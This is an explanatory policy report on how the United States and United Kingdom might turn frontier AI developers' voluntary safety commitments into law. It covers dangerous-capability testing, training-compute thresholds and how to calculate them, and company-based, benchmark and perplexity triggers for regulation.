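# Mandatory size reporting and dangerous-capability testing for frontier AI developers in the United States and United Kingdom

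## What companies have promised and what a law would add

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of what AI can currently do. The few companies that have trained one, or begun to, are usually called frontier developers, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023 they have made a series of voluntary public promises to governments to test their models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help people make weapons, and to act on what they find. The United States and the United Kingdom now face the question of which promises to turn into law, and whether to also require developers to report each model's size.

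In everyday use, a model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers inside it that are adjusted during training. Most laws instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, including later rounds of training where a law counts them. Training compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A model with few parameters can take more FLOP to train than a bigger model if it is trained on much more text.

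The weapons at issue are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Testers want to know a model's uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. A model that only repeats what a textbook or a search engine would supply gives little uplift, however alarming its answers look.

### The promises, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration announced the first round of commitments, from seven companies, on July 21, 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

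The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises, two of which bear on weapons. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means playing the attacker and trying to draw out harmful behavior. This testing would pay significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a model might "lower barriers to entry" for developing or acquiring a weapon. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. The companies also promised to publish a report on every significant new release, including the results of dangerous-capability tests as far as they could responsibly disclose them. The remaining promises range from cybersecurity to watermarks on AI-generated images.

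The scope clause in that text is ambiguous. Promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. If the frontier means the models of July 2023, the clause covers nearly everything a leading developer has released since, but if the frontier moves with the field, the clause excludes any model that only matches its rivals. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration described the promises as a first step toward binding obligations.

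In November 2023 the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The chair's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading developers at the time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to a press release that the UK government (2023) issued the same day, companies and governments would collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for harms to national security, safety and society. Governments also got a role in seeing that outside testing happens, which the July commitments had left to the companies. In the UK that role belongs to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to require testing.

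The most detailed promises date from the next summit, in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of May 21, 2024, which had sixteen signatories, including the big American developers, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had signed by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework setting out which dangers it tests for, what its thresholds are and what it does when a model crosses them.

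Under the Seoul text, a threshold can be either a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must act, or a risk threshold, which is a level of expected harm that combines probability and severity. In the extreme, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

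Twelve companies published frameworks after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The researchers concede that the criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

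The wording is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to hold a company to its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" even for steps as significant as pausing development. None scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Outsiders often cannot tell from such a document whether the company has kept to it.

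### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration has continued with voluntary arrangements. In early August 2026 it met the main AI companies at the White House. The meeting produced a new voluntary framework, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration declined to publish the framework, which leaves the public with no way to judge whether anyone complies.

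The next agreement was public. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed a page of text with the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its other name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company is to set up:

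1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
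4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump defended self-policing partly on practical grounds, saying that models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into". That is a fair description of the difficulty, but it applies equally to the outside auditors in the accord's third layer.

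The signatories disagree about how much they have settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the measures could later be written into "laws or regulations", and that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start". Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as more settled and credited the companies with "accepting responsibility". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement currently creates no new regulatory requirements.

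The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, 2026 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them. (The December statement refers to SpaceX where the September reports have xAI; both are Musk's.)

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
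| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It adds a little, because by New Year anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the deadlines are for hiring people and holding meetings. Stan observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and there is also none for publishing an audit. The last commitment is weaker still, because the companies promise only that they "will aim to" convene the board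 committee, according to the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

The best-documented case of a company appearing to fall short of such a promise is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model free for anyone to use on March 25, 2025, and published nothing about safety testing with it. Developers describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests in a document called a model card. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on April 3 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". A week later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google did not say in its statement to the magazine whether the UK or US government institutes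 had evaluated the model. Google had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini.

Google published a model card about a month after releasing Gemini 2.5. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The letter, PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), relies on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, under which signatories explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing a model's risks. A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The company also confirmed that AISI received the model only after the March 25 release.

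The lawmakers seem to be right that Google broke its commitment under paragraph VIII, since it left the question open even when a reporter asked it directly. Their complaint about testing before release is weaker. Under the Seoul text, companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and a company's home government is the one where it has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, so AISI had no clear claim to see the model before release. The text also sets no deadline for publishing, so a company that explains itself months late can still say it has complied.

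Nobody had the authority to settle the argument. In July 2025 a member of parliament had asked the government for its assessment of Google's compliance. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the reply from the minister Feryal Clark, who wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers. The government had little means of enforcement, because the Seoul commitments include no penalty and no procedure for complaints.

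### The five parts of a binding rule

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a national system. To turn them into a rule that a court or regulator could apply, lawmakers have to decide who the rule covers, what triggers the duty, what the developer must do, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

A voluntary promise covers only the companies that sign it. Amazon and Microsoft signed commitments in July 2023 and again at Seoul, but neither is among the six signatories of the 2026 accord. A law can cover companies that would rather stay out, but it has to define them in terms that leave little room for dispute. The Seoul definition of frontier AI leaves more room because it depends on whether a model can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The main advantage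 of a threshold based on training compute, revenue or spending is that a developer can tell from its own records whether it exceeds the threshold, often before it has a finished model to test.

The trigger is the event that starts a developer's duty to report or test. It could be the start of a training run, a particular test result, the model's first use inside the company, or its public release. The Gemini dispute was partly about the trigger, because Google considered a worldwide "experimental" release to the public too early for a model card. A duty that begins only at public release also does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

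Companies' existing promises cover testing much more than size. The 2023 White House text, the Seoul text and the four layers of the 2026 accord include no promise to disclose a model's training compute or parameter count. Mandatory size reporting would therefore be a new obligation, while mandatory testing would mostly make an existing promise binding. The hard part of a testing law is specifying which tests count and what result obliges a developer to hold a model back. Under the accord, each company has until the end of January to put its own minimum standards in place.

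Checking the size a company reports for a model takes a scale audit, in which someone outside the company confirms that the figure is true and complete. Checking its tests for weapons capabilities takes people who understand weapons, and some of what they know is secret. OpenAI's blueprint supports a federal role on the ground that the government has classified intelligence and CBRN expertise that no private company can replicate. The accord's external auditors will work for the companies that hire them, and anyone drafting a statute would have to decide whether that is independent enough.

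The last part is the consequence, which could be a fine, an order to withhold a model, or liability for the harm it causes. It depends heavily on the other four parts. California already allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If the framework says that the company "may consider" a pause, a company that briefly considers one and then releases the model has arguably complied.

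## How a law measures the size of a model

Laws count training compute mainly because a parameter count leaves out how much training a model received. Developers train language models on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes as much computation as training one with 100 billion parameters on 150 trillion. If a law set a limit on parameters, a developer could stay under it by training a smaller model for longer. Many developers already favor smaller models trained for longer because they are cheaper to run.

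A parameter count can also be ambiguous. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that its model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token. Either figure could reasonably be given as the model's size, though the first is about 18 times the second.

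Training compute depends on the model's working size and the amount of training. Developers have to plan it in advance, because it determines how many chips they need and for how long.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

One method starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting a token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the result is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

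A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP by this formula, just under the 10^26 threshold in California's law. But developers keep training a model after this first stage, called pretraining. They fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. If this later training adds 15% more compute, the total is 1.035 × 10^26 and the model crosses the threshold, which it would not do under a law that counted only pretraining.

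The simple formula also works worst for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains on one in every four generated tokens, generation accounts for 8 of every 14 operations. A company that counted only the training step would report less than half of the operations used in this stage.

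The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 60 days (5.184 million seconds) at 40% utilization, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The total is about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, again just over the threshold. At 38% utilization, the same run would total 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under it. Coverage near the threshold can therefore depend on a quantity that engineers usually know only to within a few percentage points.

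An estimate from chip-hours also depends on which peak speed is used. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. The American laws count both kinds of operation equally. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on a version of this chip. At the 16-bit peak, the chips could have done 9.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the 3.3 × 10^24 from the first formula implies a utilization of 34%, a normal figure. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, and someone who used the 8-bit peak and assumed the usual 40% utilization would have got more than double the right answer.

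The two methods draw on different records, which is useful to anyone checking a reported figure.

### The lines in current laws and bills

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold to American policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. The current general-purpose thresholds have no lower level for a particular danger.

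The EU AI Act (2024) sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which covers pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria that include its number of parameters, benchmark results and number of users.

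California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the National Law Review. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Any model above the threshold is a frontier model by definition, so its developer cannot rebut the classification.

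The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations in its text of July 22, 2026. (The text prints it as "10✖26", presumably because an exponent went missing. Read literally, that is 260 operations, which would cover every model.) The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Companies often build a new version by training an old one further. If the first version took 8 × 10^25 operations and the next adds 3 × 10^25, the second version is over the threshold even though neither round of training was.

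It is less clear what happens when one company modifies another's model. Under the July text, a frontier developer is one that has itself trained a frontier model with the required computing power. A startup that downloads a very large open model and adjusts it using little compute therefore seems to fall outside this definition, whatever the adjustment does. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, by contrast, the modifier takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

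New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The UK has no statute on frontier models, so it has no statutory size threshold.

Two further American proposals use the lower, European figure. One is a draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its policy ideas as legislation. The other is SB 27, which a California state senator introduced on December 8, 2026. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers companies based on how much they spend, according to the Reason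 Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

| Law or bill | Compute line | Money test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the main duties |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
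| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
| California SB 27, "very large" developer | 10^25, for at least one model | More than $1 billion of frontier AI research and development spending in 12 months |
| Michigan HB 4668 | None | At least $100 million of spending in the past year and $5 million on any single model |

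The money tests exist mostly to spare small companies. Under SB 53, a developer that meets only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report, while one that also meets the revenue test must write and publish a safety framework, according to the California Assembly analysis of the bill. Legislators first set the revenue line at $100 million, then raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to another California Assembly committee analysis (2025). They also removed models below the compute line from the bill.

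A revenue test based on the previous calendar year lags behind a fast-growing company. *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says* (Dina, 2026) describes a draft filing that puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.1 billion. A company growing that fast could pass $500 million in February and not become a "large" developer until the following January. The FRONTIER Act text avoids most of this delay by looking back over 36 months on the first day of every month.

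Its upper tier is also easy for the leading companies to reach. Anthropic passed $5 billion of revenue in half a year. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have spent roughly $34 billion over the 36 months to the end of that quarter. Only some of this counts, because the bill covers spending on development, training, security and evaluation, and much of Anthropic's computing serves customers. But about 30% would be enough to reach $10 billion.

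Both kinds of money test have a gap for a company that raises billions from investors but sells nothing. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer with only the lighter duties. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it would fall into neither upper tier, because each requires revenue as well as spending. The July text also counts the revenue and spending of "affiliates" together, but defines them only as companies linked "through an intermediary". This seems to exclude directly owned subsidiaries, which is probably a drafting mistake.

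Who can change these thresholds also differs. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold as technology changes. An earlier version of California's bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology recommends changes for the Legislature to decide on. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

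Under the federal text, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute and monetary thresholds and must review at least every two years whether an increase is warranted. Lowering a threshold would take a new act of Congress.

### Whether training compute tracks danger

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the main case for compute thresholds. They argued that training compute correlates with a model's abilities and risks, that a developer can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They proposed using a threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger. They thought the results of that scrutiny should then help determine which safeguards a developer needs.

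Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubted that compute thresholds would work even as a filter. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small recent models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. She also thought policymakers overestimated how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

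These positions overlap, since Heim and Koessler also called compute an imperfect proxy and expected regulators to update the thresholds. If training methods did not change, more compute would generally produce a more capable model, and a fixed threshold would work reasonably well. In practice, how long a threshold remains useful depends on how fast the methods improve.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has some dangerous ability today, a developer could reach the same ability with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The two-year figure is well under the European line and below what DeepSeek-V3 used in 2024. The compute needed for an ability that first appears at the American line would fall below the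 European line in about fifteen months.

The extrapolation probably overstates how quickly small developers catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in training methods help more at large scale than at small scale. In Davidson's example, which uses made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A developer working at 10^24 may therefore get less than the full sixfold annual gain. Even half that rate, a threefold gain each year, would bring the two-year figure down to 1.1 × 10^25.

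This makes it hard to defend the FRONTIER Act's one-way power, which lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary is supposed to set them so that they cover the models that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware brings more harmless models over the thresholds, which is a reason to raise them. But better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, and the Under Secretary can't lower the thresholds in response. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency compounds to a 36-fold gain over a two-year review period.

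The most important new evidence suggests that the threshold may already be too high. In 2025 the usual worry was that it would become too low, as cheaper computing brought more developers over it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this risk "scope creep" and presents California's yearly review as the remedy.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and often considerably less. He added that public estimates for the models had typically been too high.

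Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes later training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The figure therefore seems to measure roughly what the American laws measure. If it covered only pretraining, later training could still take many of the models over the legal threshold, as in the 15% example. The European count could be higher for some models, because it adds the computation a larger model uses to write training text for a smaller one.

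The figure also covers only "most" Claude models, and a company's cheapest models help make up that majority. Vladimir Nesov, a well-informed outsider, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, sold as Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26, three times the threshold, for the mid-sized Opus 4 models, but now believes that some of them were below it.

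A law can cover a company without covering all of its models. A single model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue then makes it a large one, so it would have to publish a safety framework. But it would have to publish transparency reports only for new or substantially modified frontier models, and a model under the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The FRONTIER Act has the same structure, since the framework it requires has to apply only to "each frontier model" of the developer. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not covered, even though the company is. Anthropic may well publish safety reports on all of them anyway, but that would be voluntary.

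These laws would not apply to a company that kept every model under 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. This is a realistic option, because Kaplan's statement means that a developer can release frontier models while staying below that threshold.

Nesov draws a milder conclusion about the most dangerous abilities. If the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then make training about three times as efficient, matching it today would still take about 10^26 FLOP. On those guesses, the threshold is about right for the strongest models of early 2026, but another year of progress at the same pace would make it too high.

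The obvious response is to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic's draft bill does. In an October post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on November 30 he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, which would make the proposed threshold about 100 times too low to mark the frontier. Kaplan's figures came out four days later. A Claude model that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP is above the proposed threshold by a factor of nine.

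Sacks has a better argument about cost. Training to 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million with the chips in the earlier example, at an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Plenty of startups can raise that much, and the price is likely to fall as chips improve. But this argument concerns what the law requires of developers who cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler's filter should catch too many models rather than too few, because later tests can be used to clear the harmless ones, while a model the filter misses is never tested. If crossing 10^25 FLOP only meant sending the government a few numbers, the cost to a startup would be small. Expensive duties such as audits could still depend on monetary thresholds.

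A model's ability can also come from computation used after training, for example when it works on a problem for longer before answering. None of the compute thresholds count this computation, so lowering a threshold would not fix this remaining weakness.

### Triggers based on the company

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to weigh several practical questions when it recommends changes to SB 53's definitions. These include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two but less well on the third, as the errors in public estimates of Claude's compute show. The same questions are useful for judging the alternatives to training compute.

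One alternative is to regulate the company rather than individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for this approach and proposes triggers such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. It argues that many of the risks come from how a developer runs its whole operation, including its security and its internal use of models, and that a trigger tied to one model's training run captures this badly.

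Kaplan's disclosure strengthens their case. He wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If both are true, a large budget produces dangerous models mainly by paying for the experiments that lead to better methods. Annual spending captures much more of that budget than the compute used in the final training run does.

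Companies can also easily predict whether they will meet a spending trigger. A company that plans to spend $2 billion on AI research next year already knows it will exceed a $1 billion threshold. Outsiders can check some of the spending, at least for companies that publish audited accounts. Deciding which spending counts is harder. A company like Google uses the same chips and staff for its frontier models, search engine and advertising, so it would have to divide the cost among them. The FRONTIER Act includes any spending "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, which leaves accountants to decide how to divide shared costs. This hardly matters for the largest companies, because they spend far more than any proposed threshold.

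A law that sets its coverage by company can draw in harmless models, such as a large firm's small translation system, unless it also says which models each duty applies to. It also misses small developers with dangerous models. A group that fine-tunes an open model for biology on a budget of $3 million would meet neither of Michigan's tests, which require a developer to spend $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model.

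SB 27 combines the two approaches. Its "very large frontier developer" has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. The spending threshold identifies the leading developers, while the compute threshold only excludes companies that spend heavily on AI without training large models. A developer could not avoid this definition by keeping every model just under 10^26 FLOP. It could do so by staying under 10^25, but that is a much tighter limit.

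California's government may go further. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, include baseline standards that the state would set and all AI companies would have to follow. The boundary of the frontier would matter less for those standards, although a rule for the whole industry also has to be light enough for its smallest companies.

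### Triggers based on benchmarks and perplexity

A law meant to find capable models could measure capability directly, most simply by covering any model that scores above a given level on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, have risen too quickly for such a threshold to last. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, according to Understanding AI. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. If a legislator had chosen 85% in 2022 as a sign of extraordinary ability, the threshold would have worked for about a year. By now it would cover many ordinary models, and MMLU could no longer separate them from the best ones.

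A combined index stays useful longer because its operators can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy. The research group Epoch AI runs one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the same work by Ho and colleagues that produced the sixfold estimate. It uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models can receive comparable scores without taking exactly the same tests.

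But a legal threshold would need everyone to use the same index. Anthropic has its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a profile of the research group. An index also changes whenever its operators add a test, so a private organization's routine update could bring a company under the law or take it out. A developer could not be sure whether the law covered it until it had built the model. It would also have an incentive to make the model do badly on the test, which it never has when competing for customers.

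OpenAI has recently proposed using perplexity, a measure between compute and benchmarks. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On November 30 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how capable their models may become, and suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

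Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the geometric mean of the recorded probabilities is one in eight, the perplexity is 8, and it falls to 7 if the mean improves to one in seven. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A perplexity of 8 is a loss of 3 bits per token. Lower numbers are better on both scales.

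Perplexity has the advantage of reflecting better methods as well as more compute. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a sixth of the operations, the compute figure drops but the loss stays the same. A staff member of the evaluation group METR, also quoted by Mowshowitz, called the measure "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Perplexity also takes longer to hit a ceiling than a multiple-choice test does. Developers can forecast loss fairly well from small training runs, so they would have some warning before crossing a threshold.

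Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The largest is that it measures the model after pretraining, so it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two products built on the same pretrained model have the same score, even if one is far better at planning an experiment. Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The second effect is more worrying for a legal rule, because a company at the limit could stop pretraining, move its chips to reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable without exceeding the limit.

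A law cannot yet use the published loss figures to set one threshold for all developers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A legislature would have to choose a single test text and a unit that does not depend on how each developer splits text into tokens, such as bits per character. It would also have to keep the text secret, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it unusually well. A developer that wanted its model to look less capable could leave similar text out of the training data. Someone outside the companies would need to hold the text and run the test on the pretrained model, which developers often do not release.

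## Reporting a model's size and checking the report

Every threshold based on training compute depends on a number that only the developer knows for certain. In the United States, the state laws with such thresholds use that number to decide which developers have duties, but they do not appear to require developers to report it.

### Which laws require a size report

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, giving its release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments. The report does not have to include training compute or parameter count. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes the law's other reporting channels. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of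 Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and large developers also send it regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Because these reports cover incidents and risks, a developer can submit them without giving a model's size.

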